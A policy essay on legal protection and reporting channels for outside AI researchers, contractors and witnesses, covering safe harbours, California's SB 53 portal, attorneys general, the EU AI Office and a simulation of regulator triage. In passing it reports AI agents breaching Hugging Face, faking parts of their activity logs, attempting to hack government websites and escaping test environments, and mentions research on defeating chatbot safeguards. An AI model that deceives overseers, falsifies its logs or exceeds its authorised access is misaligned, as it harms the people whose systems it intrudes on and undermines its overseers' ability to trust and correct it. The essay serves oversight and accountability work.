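The proposal covers any undesirable behaviour in a released model, including hate speech, copyright infringement and security flaws. It does not cover testing before release, so it would not help the contractor in case B. A company also cannot promise that the state will not prosecute. Asking an image generator for sexual pictures of children may be a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue their own guidance or safe harbours for such tests.

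They insisted that the developer should not be the only one to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. This is the most important condition, because without it the developer could withdraw its promise whenever it chose, and the promise would give researchers little protection.

### Later proposals and official support

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour for outside researchers, according to a report for California's governor by Bommasani and colleagues. They supported the idea, compared it with the protection that cybersecurity testers receive, and thought it would produce more evidence about AI risks. California has not yet acted on this, and SB 53 contains no such safe harbour.

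Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the argument to the federal government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had done nothing comparable for AI safety research.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in 2025 by Longpre and a larger group from security, law and machine learning, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and common rules for researchers. Developers would run disclosure programmes that covered many kinds of flaw and included a legal safe harbour, and shared infrastructure would pass reports to other companies with the same problem. Researchers would have to do more than under the first proposal, but they would also have a better defence, because a completed report would give them a dated record of what they tested and whom they told.

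*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that both developers and legislators adopt safe harbours that protect professional auditors, as well as independent researchers, from lawsuits and account closures. An auditor may earn a small fee for examining a model worth billions, and could face a ruinous lawsuit if a critical finding lowered the developer's share price. But if auditors had complete immunity and developers could blame them for missing a danger, nobody would be liable for the harm. The report therefore recommends making protection depend on whether the auditor followed established good practice.

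### What developers have promised

OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues compared OpenAI's terms with those of six other developers.

| Developer | Promise to researchers in early 2024 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for security research, "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | Unclear which activities qualify |
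| Anthropic | Safe harbour for security research | Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith |
| Meta | Safe harbour for some security and privacy research on Llama 2 | Meta alone decides who acted in good faith |
| Cohere | Permission to attack its models in tests | Researchers must report harmful outputs immediately; no safe harbour |
| Google, Inflection and Midjourney | None | |

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Some have instead paid selected people to attack their models. Anthropic began inviting researchers to look for ways round its safeguards in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to approved applicants who could defeat GPT-5's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave participants permission to look for flaws, but they had to sign a confidentiality agreement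 that stopped them from telling the public what they found. Schemes like this are therefore a poor substitute for a safe harbour.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, published standard terms for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts them recognises good-faith testing as authorised, agrees not to sue, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but does not name any organisation that has adopted the terms.

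The terms apply only to systems that the organisation owns or controls. That could be a problem for someone testing a hospital's chatbot that runs on another company's model, because the hospital can't give permission on the developer's behalf. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guide to its older terms for security research, tells both sides to look to common best practices if they disagree about whether someone acted in good faith. Security researchers have had decades to develop such practices, but AI researchers still disagree about basic matters, such as whether to publish the prompts that defeat a safeguard.

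### Misusers who claim to be researchers

Developers raise the serious objection that someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be testing the safeguards, and may ask the same questions as a real researcher.

In 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts of several scientists whose work looked suspiciously close to weapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists' intentions were harmless, but the scientists had bypassed its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Closing the accounts seems reasonable on those facts, since a developer that had to wait for proof of bad intent could do very little.

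Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only those who followed the rules, and that researchers would have to show this afterwards. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a promise not to sue gives a would-be poisoner almost nothing. A breach-of-contract claim would not have deterred them anyway, and prosecutors could still charge them. The answer is much weaker for account closures, because finding out later that someone broke the rules does not undo the harm if the model has already given them dangerous instructions.

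They therefore suggest that researchers register their accounts with the developer in advance, stating who they are, which forbidden subjects they plan to test and when. If the developer's software flagged an unregistered account, the developer could suspend it. If the account was registered, the developer would check whether the person belonged to a recognised institution, whether the questions matched the plan and whether the person had broken the disclosure rules. A researcher could appeal against a suspension to an independent reviewer, who would decide within, for example, 30 days.

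Under another version, universities and non-profit organisations would approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

The scientists whom Anthropic blocked would have failed these tests, because they hid where they were and what they were doing. But registration has two drawbacks for honest researchers. It lets the developer recognise when its model is being tested, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests, and it favours people at institutions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between allowing research and preventing misuse needs more empirical study.

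A sensible compromise would be for developers to offer protection from lawsuits to everyone who follows the rules, since this adds little danger, but keep the power to suspend accounts immediately. They would have to give a reason for each suspension, and someone independent would have to review it quickly.

### The researcher in case A

A researcher who finds a wording that defeats a model's refusals has almost certainly broken the developer's terms of service. The developer can close the account, and the researcher's only remedy may be an internal appeal. A claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act would be weak after the Copyright Office's 2024 statement. A computer-misuse claim would also be doubtful if the researcher used only an ordinary account, but stronger if the researcher opened another account after a ban. The Justice Department's policy makes federal prosecution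 unlikely if the researcher takes care to avoid harm.

Publishing the result creates different risks. An accurate report of the model's failure rate should survive a defamation claim, and a California court might strike out a contract claim that was really aimed at the publication. Publishing the exact wording could help people who want to cultivate a pathogen, and would break the disclosure rules that most safe harbours depend on. The researcher would do better to publish only the failure rate and give the wording to the developer and, if necessary, a regulator.

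OpenAI's 2024 terms might cover this work, but they refer to "academic" research, which may not include research by people without a university post. The registration scheme may exclude the same people.

### The electrician in case C

The electrician's legal risks come from a confidentiality agreement with the operator or the subcontractor, and from trade-secret law, which could cover the building's layout and electrical capacity. The electrician has not tested anything and has no account to lose, but the operator can tell the subcontractor to take them off the site. Whistleblower law may help against the subcontractor, though probably not against the operator.

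Section 1833(b) would protect a confidential report to a US official only if the electrician suspected a violation of law. No general US law requires the operator of a large data centre to declare it as a possible AI training site, so an undeclared building is not in itself a violation. The electrician could still report a missing building permit or illegal generators and mention the computing equipment as part of the description. Someone who only thought the public ought to know about the building would not have the immunity. In the EU, the electrician would still have to show that the secrecy amounted to misconduct or wrongdoing.

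The electrician's legal risk also depends on who owns the building. If it belongs to a secret government programme, disclosing its layout could be a serious crime, and none of the defences against a company's lawsuit would apply. Clark and Sohn's plan for nuclear inspection would have forbidden such prosecutions, but no country has such a law for data centres.

### What a law for outsiders would have to add

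An employment statute can take several things for granted, such as a boss, a salary and lawful access to the evidence. A law that protected outsiders would have to supply rules on each of these points:

- **Who must not retaliate.** The ban would have to bind the developer or data-centre operator directly, whether or not it had ever employed or paid the reporter.
- **How people may gather evidence.** Employees usually come across evidence at work, whereas a researcher has to test the model to get it. The law would have to protect the testing as well as the report, and set rules for doing it safely.
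- **What counts as retaliation.** The list would need to include closing accounts, withdrawing research access, bringing baseless lawsuits and putting pressure on the reporter's employer, university or visa sponsor.
- **Which other laws give way.** The statute would have to override conflicting terms of service and confidentiality agreements, and give immunity from computer-misuse, copyright-circumvention and trade-secret claims for conduct that followed its rules.
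- **Who decides good faith.** A court or an independent reviewer would have to make the final decision, even if the developer could suspend an account in an emergency.
- **What the reporter can recover.** Instead of ordering back pay, a court would need the power to restore an account, award a fixed sum and make the developer pay legal fees.

These provisions would help the researcher in case A the most. They would help the electrician only if the law also protected confidential reports of serious dangers that break no existing rule, or if the government first required operators to declare their sites.

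## Where a report can go

Someone who decides to report a danger despite these legal risks has to choose a recipient, because no single office deals with dangerous AI models. A state emergency agency, two attorneys general, a department of the European Commission, the developers and several non-profit groups take reports, but each accepts different information from different people.

### California's portal

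In SB 53, the California Legislature ordered the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to provide a way for "a frontier developer or a member of the public" to report a critical safety incident. Cal OES, which is better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes, runs an online portal for this purpose. The reporter needs no connection with the developer. A report must contain:

- the date of the incident;
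- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model.

Outsiders often can't answer the last question. The operators of RubyGems, for example, did not know whose agents were flooding their library, let alone whether the agents came from an internal test. The second item is even harder, because the reporter has to argue that the event meets a legal definition.

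That definition excludes most warnings. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, which outsiders are very unlikely to see because it usually happens on the developer's own computers. Most members of the public will therefore have nothing that qualifies to report until somebody has been hurt.

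Arnold and Llerena tested the definition on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had caused no injuries and only limited financial loss, so only the deception category could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have used every available means to solve their task. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking ability and, as far as anyone knew, not to provoke deception. The incident also had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which was the hardest condition to meet.

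On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About two weeks later, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes it easier to argue that there was deception, but does not settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. The definition is hard even for specialist lawyers to apply, so an ordinary user has little hope of applying it.

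The definition also covers only models above SB 53's computing threshold. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. If such a model is below the threshold, the worm's victims have no critical safety incident to report, however much damage the worm does. Matias and Zhang, writing about New York's similar law, add that a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot easily observe what the model does afterwards. Then the users and the people they harm may be the only witnesses.

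A narrow definition makes sense for developers because the state can fine them for failing to report, so they need to know what the law expects. The public faces no such penalty, and the state could let people report near misses without requiring them to. The best argument against this is that the state would have more reports to read. Arnold and Llerena would also widen the developers' duty to include unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or failed safeguards. In August, OpenAI itself called for the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

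Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public. SB 53 does not require it to reply. It can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but the law gives it no power of its own to demand a developer's documents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to the portal, promises confidentiality but does not mention anonymity. SB 53 also exempts the reports from the state's public records law.

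The first official figures are due in an annual report that SB 53 requires from January 2027. The report will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it will omit any reports from the public that the office leaves unread. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists work California still has to do, including getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

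### The attorneys general of California and New York

A state attorney general can investigate companies for breaking the law and take them to court. The office is a better place than the portal to send many reports about AI, because a company can break the law without hurting anybody. For example, a developer may violate SB 53 as soon as it publishes a misleading statement about its safety framework.

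California's Labor Code requires the attorney general to run a whistleblower hotline for people who have information about possible violations by companies. Callers don't have to be employees. The office refers each call to the appropriate authority and keeps the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also lets covered employees use the hotline to report catastrophic risks even if no law has been broken.

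California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can force a company to produce evidence. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He is investigating the breach even though another part of the state government had decided that nobody needed to report it.

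Bonta does not have to act on a report or tell the reporter what he has done, so a private citizen may never learn whether anyone has read theirs. A watchdog group can keep an accusation in the news for months. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February, Bonta's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the group's second accusation, made in September, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control.

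New York has sought reports more actively. On 17 September, Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who knew of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to contact her (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). The appeal was aimed at workers, but James invited "anyone with information" about AI technologies that were violating the law to respond (*Prosecutors vs. AI*, Our Town Downtown), so users and neighbours can too. Her office accepts complaints through a secure portal and treats them as confidential.

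A legal briefing on Mondaq lists the laws New York Attorney General Letitia James can use, including the state's data-security law, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and, from 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act. So the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which worries independent researchers, can also be used against a developer whose agents break into other people's systems. In November James created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and give technical help to investigations across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

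In October 2025, James's office opened a public portal for reports about federal immigration officers. Most of the submissions in one month were irrelevant, and they included pages of racist abuse, according to records described in Straight Arrow's *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs*. A portal on AI may provoke less anger, but not every submission will be a careful report from an engineer.

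### The European Union's two routes

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. It is meant for people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors, who suspect a breach of the EU's AI Act. They can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous. An encrypted inbox lets the AI Office ask them questions and update them on progress without learning who they are. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter, which is often useless if an investigator has questions for the sender.

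The AI Office can also do more with a report than Cal OES can. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

People without a professional connection can use Article 85 of the AI Act. Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products follow the rules. The complainant need not be a worker, a victim or an EU citizen. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not guarantee an investigation, anonymity or protection from retaliation.

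People may also be directed to the wrong body. National authorities mostly supervise AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, while the AI Office supervises the general-purpose models on which many such systems run. A user with evidence about a model could therefore complain to an authority that has no power over its developer. This matters less when the same company makes a chatbot and the model it runs on, because the AI Office then has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the chatbot.

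Under Article 89, only companies that build products on a model can complain about it directly to the AI Office. A firm that sells diagnostic software to hospitals could do so if the underlying model seemed to break the rules, but a patient whom the software had misdiagnosed could not.

### The developer's own channels

Only the developer can fix a hosted model, and it can often do so within days, which is a strong practical reason to tell the developer first. Large developers usually have separate reporting channels for employees and the public.

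SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel only for covered employees. The EU's whistleblower directive also requires companies with at least 50 workers to have a channel. Under the directive, companies must accept reports from their own workers and may accept them from other people who deal with the company through work. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) overstates this requirement when it argues that companies must also open these channels to suppliers, customers and outside evaluators.

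AIWI has a stronger case when it says that wider access is practical. It points out that Meta and OpenAI already have public channels for raising concerns, which they could extend to the United States, and that broader channels in the EU have not been overwhelmed with reports. AIWI campaigns for this change, so independent figures would be more persuasive.

Britain may soon require employers to have whistleblowing procedures and follow up on the reports they receive. According to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), the duty might apply to private companies with 50 or more employees. The government is also considering making it easier to report to a regulator by dropping the requirement that workers reasonably believe their information is "substantially true".

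An internal channel is of little use to people who think the company will punish them for using it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may have to decide whether to raise their own concerns without knowing either.

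Under SB 53, a frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a way for the public to contact it. An email address would probably be enough, and the law does not require the developer to answer. Some developers also have forms for reporting flaws, but these may not cover dangerous answers. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, for example, it excluded problems with the content of its models' answers and directed people to a separate feedback form. A report that a model gave help with a pathogen could then arrive among complaints about wrong answers. A researcher who includes transcripts will usually reveal their account as well.

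### The campaign to publish policies

In 2025 AIWI and a group of other organisations and academics began a campaign called Publish Your Policies. They ask AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies and evidence of how well those policies work. If a policy is public, employees can get advice on it before they use it, without looking it up on a company computer. Publication may help third-party workers even more, since they often can't see the developer's internal documents and have no other way to find out whether they can use its reporting channel.

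When the campaign began, OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published a full policy, which it did in 2024 after the scandal over its exit agreements. SB 53 now requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, but it does not require them to publish their policies.

A published policy only promises how a company will handle reports. The company could provide better evidence by publishing how many people reported, how long it took to respond, and how many of those people still worked there a year later, though if there were very few reports, these figures might identify someone.

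### Advisers, lawyers and public databases

Many people aren't sure whether they have seen anything worth reporting. AIWI runs a free service called Third Opinion for people who work on frontier AI. They can ask a question anonymously, without including confidential information, and AIWI finds independent experts to answer it. The experts can say whether a described practice sounds dangerous, but they can't examine the evidence or compel anyone to act. Leaving out confidential information protects the person asking, though some questions make little sense without that information. The service is designed for insiders, so it suits contractors better than ordinary users.

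Legal groups such as Whistleblower Aid, an American non-profit that represented Frances Haugen, and the Signals Network help people decide where to take a disclosure and how to limit the risk. Communication between a client and a lawyer is generally confidential, which a conversation with a campaign group may not be.

Psst, another non-profit, lets technology workers deposit information in an encrypted "safe". Its lawyers look for deposits about the same problem, so that people may be able to come forward together. This could help when each witness has only part of the information, as the people who noticed traces of OpenAI's agents in May and June did. But those witnesses worked for unrelated organisations, and most did not realise they had seen anything worth depositing.

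Public databases collect incidents for researchers and policymakers. The AI Incident Database, open since 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors review them. It covers events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did, a much wider definition than California's. A submission normally has to link to a published account, so the database is useful for preserving what journalists have already found, but a witness with private evidence would have to publish it elsewhere first.

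The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned, is more useful for private evidence about a model. In April 2025 it published a warning about two techniques that got past the safeguards of chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A researcher working alone would have had to contact each company separately. The center can't make a company fix anything, but a company may find the center harder to ignore than a stranger.

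### A hotline for AI

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed an AI safety hotline in MIT Technology Review in September 2024, a few months after the "Right to Warn" letter. He wanted employees of AI companies to be able to talk informally with an impartial expert before deciding whether to make a formal report. A worker with a vague worry may be unwilling to accuse an employer of endangering the public but willing to ask whether the worry is reasonable. The hotline could also spare regulators some mistaken reports. But a useful conversation about an unreleased model may require the caller to reveal confidential information, and that disclosure would need legal protection.

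In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, Frazier (2026) has since proposed a different service, an online portal where consumers would tell state attorneys general about their experiences with AI products. He argues that consumers will be the first to notice when a product goes wrong, and that their accounts would show officials what usually happens rather than what makes the news. He concedes that respondents may not be typical. To reduce this bias, he would ask for good and neutral experiences as well as complaints.

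The consumer version would be open to outsiders, but it is better suited to fraud and false advertising than to catastrophic risks. Few consumers will ask a model for help with a pathogen, and those who do are unlikely to report it to a prosecutor. It could still help identify rare faults, because a single recipient could combine transcripts that each looked like a fluke. This would work nationally only if the states shared what they received.

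### The main channels compared

| Channel | Who may use it | What it accepts | Anonymity | What the recipient can do | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES portal | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | Confidential | Review the report and pass it on | Not required |
| California attorney general's hotline | Anyone | Possible violations of law; catastrophic risks from covered employees | Confidential during initial review | Investigate and sue, or refer | Not required |
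| New York attorney general's portal | Anyone, though aimed at AI workers | Unsafe or illegal conduct | Confidential | Investigate and sue | None promised |
| EU AI Office tool | People professionally connected to a developer | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes | Demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines | Updates through an encrypted inbox |
| Article 85 complaint | Anyone | Infringements of the AI Act | Not guaranteed | Investigate AI systems | Depends on the authority |
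| Developer's internal channel under SB 53 | Covered employees | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Yes | Correct the problem | Monthly updates |
| Developer's public contact or flaw form | Anyone | Varies | Varies | Correct the problem | Not required |
| Third Opinion | People working on frontier AI | Questions without confidential details | Yes | Give advice | Experts' answers |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Published accounts of harm or near harm | Possible | Publish a record | Not required |

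The channels that promise both anonymity and some form of reply are all for people who work in the industry. Outsiders can use most of the others, but would usually have to either trust the recipient with their name or report without expecting a reply.

### Going public

When every other channel has failed, a person can go to a journalist or publish the evidence. People disagree about whether the law should protect this, mainly when the person owes someone confidentiality. An American who has signed nothing and learned nothing in confidence is mostly free to publish what a chatbot said, but risks a closed account or a lawsuit.

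Transparency International's principles for whistleblower laws would protect disclosures to the media and other outside parties when there is urgent or grave danger, or when wrongdoing that affects the public remains unaddressed. The EU's whistleblower directive is similar. When deciding whether a disclosure is protected, the European Court of Human Rights weighs factors such as the public interest in the information, its accuracy, the harm done by disclosing it and whether another channel was available.

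The court applied this test in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents about its clients' taxes. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, and the European court ruled that this violated his freedom of expression. His position resembled that of the contractor in case B, because the documents concerned other companies' conduct and their release harmed his own employer. The judges accepted this harm but gave more weight to the public interest.

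Publicity can also produce results when official channels don't. OpenAI changed its exit agreements after press coverage. According to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*, the research lab Transluce reported in September that apparent OpenAI agents had tried to hack the US Department of Education's website, and OpenAI confirmed this. That week the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell his government about an agent's intrusion into a national health database. If a developer can be slow to inform a government, the public has reason to doubt that a private report will reach the right people in time.

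Companies reply that a public disclosure can reveal trade secrets or a way to defeat a safeguard, and that nobody can withdraw it afterward. SB 53 addresses these concerns by letting developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents and requiring officials to consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. Publicity can also prompt a company to destroy evidence, and if the source misunderstood a test, it can ruin a company that did nothing wrong.

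AIWI and CARMA advise against seeking protection for public disclosure in American law, where such protection lacks precedent. This looks like a tactical judgment more than an objection in principle, since legislators who support confidential reporting might vote against a bill that also protected leaks to newspapers. But without that protection, if a regulator ignored a warning about imminent danger, the person who gave it would have to choose between staying silent and going public unprotected.

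A limited right to go public would answer most of the companies' concerns. It could apply only when the danger is grave and either the authorities have failed to act or there is no time to ask them. It could also protect disclosure of only the information needed to explain the danger. For example, a whistleblower can tell the public that a model has repeatedly escaped its test environment without publishing the model's weights.

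### Case A: the researcher's report

A researcher who finds a way past a model's refusals should first report it to the developer, through its security or safety contact or, if it has neither, a general address. The report should include the exact wording used, say how often the method works, and request a reply by a specific date. If similar wording works on other companies' models, the CERT Coordination Center may be able to coordinate the response.

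If the developer does nothing, the California portal will probably not help. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has followed a user's instructions instead of deceiving its developer, so the researcher couldn't honestly explain why this was a critical safety incident. Cal OES might read the report anyway, but it would have no duty to do so.

The attorney general is a better choice if the developer has publicly claimed that its model reliably refuses such requests. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Once the researcher has shown the developer that the claim is wrong, the developer will find it much harder to rely on that exception if it repeats the claim. The first report may therefore be useful even if the developer never answers, because it proves what the company knew and when. If the developer never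 made such a claim, or the danger is too small to count as catastrophic, there may be no violation to report.

In Europe the researcher could argue that the developer had failed to reduce a serious risk, which the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to do. The AI Office's reporting tool may be closed to someone who tests models as a hobby. They can file a complaint under Article 85, which is more likely to reach an authority with the power to act if it concerns the chatbot as well as the model.

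### Case B: the contractor's report

The contractor whose test results are missing from a safety report needs advice first. Third Opinion could ask an expert whether it is normal to leave out such results, as long as the contractor did not identify the model or reveal the results. A lawyer could then review the confidentiality agreement and the documents.

The contractor could reasonably ask the testing firm what happened to the results, but the firm depends on the developer for work and may prefer not to know. The developer's anonymous channel under SB 53 is for its own covered employees, so the contractor could use it only if the developer had chosen to open it to others.

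The California portal is again the wrong place to report a missing test result, because it is not an incident. The state's attorney general can investigate whether the developer failed to publish a proper summary of its risk assessments, and can demand the originals. The contractor would only need to tell the office which tests to ask for. In New York, Attorney General Letitia James has already invited such reports, although the RAISE Act does not take effect until January.

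If the developer offers the model in the EU, the AI Office may be the best recipient. The contractor has the necessary professional connection, can stay anonymous and can answer questions through the inbox. The AI Office may also know whether the developer gave it the missing results in private, so it could quickly tell whether there was anything to investigate. The contractor would lose most of these advantages by going to a newspaper first, and no US whistleblower law would clearly protect that disclosure.

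### Case C: the electrician's report

The electrician has seen a large undeclared building full of computing equipment but doesn't know what it will run. The Cal OES portal asks for the date of an incident, and there hasn't been one. California's attorney general would ask which law the operator had broken, and the electrician may have no answer. The electrician can't use a developer's channels either, and may not know which developer, if any, is involved.

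Other authorities might accept a report about part of the concern. A local building department could check the permits, and an air-quality regulator could check the backup generators. The US Bureau of Industry and Security would want to know if the chips seemed to have reached another country illegally. In the EU, operators generally have to report energy data for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, except for sites used only for defence. Hiding a large site there could therefore break energy law even if it broke no AI law.

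Each authority would look for its own kind of violation. The building department might find that the permits were in order and close the file. The energy regulator would learn how much electricity the site used but have no reason to ask what the chips were computing. The AI Office might recognise that a secret training site is important, but the electrician has no evidence of a model to give it, and the building department has no obvious reason to send its file to Brussels. If the permits and energy reports were in order, the electrician could report truthfully to all of these authorities without giving any of them grounds to find out what the building was for.

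## How reports are checked and acted on

An office that takes reports from anyone will receive many that are mistaken, trivial or invented, and its staff may overlook the serious ones among them. This is the most important practical objection to community reporting, and its supporters have long known about it. Rotblat feared that constant allegations of violations would overwhelm a nuclear reporting system and could even cause international crises. The usual remedy is triage, or sorting reports by urgency and credibility before investigating them. But triage also takes staff time, and staff will sometimes discard a report that mattered.

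### Junk reports and good reports

The developers of curl, a data-transfer program, recently received too many bad reports and then too many good ones. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Daniel Stenberg tried several ways to discourage junk written with AI before he closed the project's bug bounty in January 2026. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. The reporters' own severity ratings were useless for triage because they labelled every report critical.

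By April, junk reports were no longer a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 per cent of them identified real vulnerabilities. Nearly all the reporters still used AI. Closing the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted money, but AI tools were also improving, so it is hard to know which change mattered more.

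In 2025, fewer than five of every 100 reports that curl received were genuine. Reports now arrive about twice as fast, and about 31 of every 200 are genuine. The volunteers waste a smaller share of their effort, but they have more than six times as many genuine reports to deal with. Developers from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. Similarly, an AI regulator that could reject every junk report might still receive more serious reports than it could investigate.

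### A simulation of four policies

In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca simulated a regulator that receives more reports than it can handle. They expect the number of reports to grow, and compare the problem to the enforcement of EU data protection law, where authorities have struggled to keep up with complaints.

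The simulated regulator receives reports from three groups. Communities are ordinary users who discuss models on sites such as Reddit and Discord. Crowdsourced reports come from organised events, such as public contests to find flaws in models. Experts are AI safety specialists. The last two columns of this table show averages that follow from the researchers' settings:

| Source | Reports per month | Work per report (arbitrary units) | Damage, compared with a community report |
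|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Crowdsourcing | 12 | 9 | About 3 to 4 times |
| Experts | 5 | 26 | At least 10 times |

Experts send only 12 per cent of the reports but create more than a third of the work. Each report has a priority score, log(1 + *ad*), where *d* is the damage the risk could do and *a*, between 0 and 1, is how easily somebody could come across or exploit it. The logarithm stops a few extreme reports from dominating, because a tenfold increase in a large risk's damage adds only about 2.3 to its score.

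The regulator has enough staff for half the work that arrives. Cebrian and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each of four policies, over 15 simulated months:

- **First come, first served.** Staff handle reports in order of arrival.
- **Random.** Staff pick reports by lot.
- **Priority.** Staff choose the reports with the highest total priority score that they have time for.
- **Priority with diversity.** Staff do the same, but adjust the scores to favour a wider range of risks.

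| Policy | Average damage per report handled | Average work per report | Damage per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Under the priority policy, the average report that staff handled concerned about three times as much potential damage as under first come, first served. These reports also took longer to handle, so the damage addressed per unit of work was about 2.4 times as high. Adding diversity reduced that figure by only about 5 per cent, which is a small loss in exchange for covering more kinds of risk, particularly if the regulator's estimates of damage are unreliable.

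Community reports made up a larger share of the reports handled under the first-come and random policies than under the two priority policies, which shifted attention towards reports from experts and crowdsourcing. This matters because people may stop reporting if nobody acts on what they send.

### Neglected reporters

Cebrian and colleagues gave each group an incentive to report that changes every month, though they did not measure trust directly. The incentive rises if the regulator handles a larger share of the group's reports than the group expects, and falls if it handles a smaller share. For example, if users expect the regulator to handle half their reports but it handles 30 per cent, and their incentive adjusts by a tenth of the difference each month, the incentive would fall by 2 per cent a month, or more than a fifth in a year.

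When the researchers added this mechanism, incentives rose for experts and fell for communities and crowdsourcing. Security and alignment risks (alignment means that a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions) became less common because the regulator kept dealing with them, but problems with user experience and content moderation came back. A regulator in this position could mistakenly think that discouraged users were silent because they had nothing to report.

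The mechanism is plausible, but the researchers assumed it. The simulation shows what would happen if people reacted to neglect this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

### Tests on real conversations

Cebrian and colleagues checked their results using WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. They treated each of the 152,296 conversations that contained toxic content as a report. They took the figures for damage and work from software that scores insults, threats and similar language, and used the number of exchanges in a conversation as a proxy for how easily someone could exploit the problem.

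The researchers compared only the first-come and priority policies. The priority policy dealt with the highest-scoring conversations earlier. This was almost guaranteed, because it sorted them by the same score that the researchers used to judge the result. A second test, on 10,165 annotated items from another chatbot, gave a similar but modest difference, with an average priority score of 0.63 under the priority policy and 0.57 without it.

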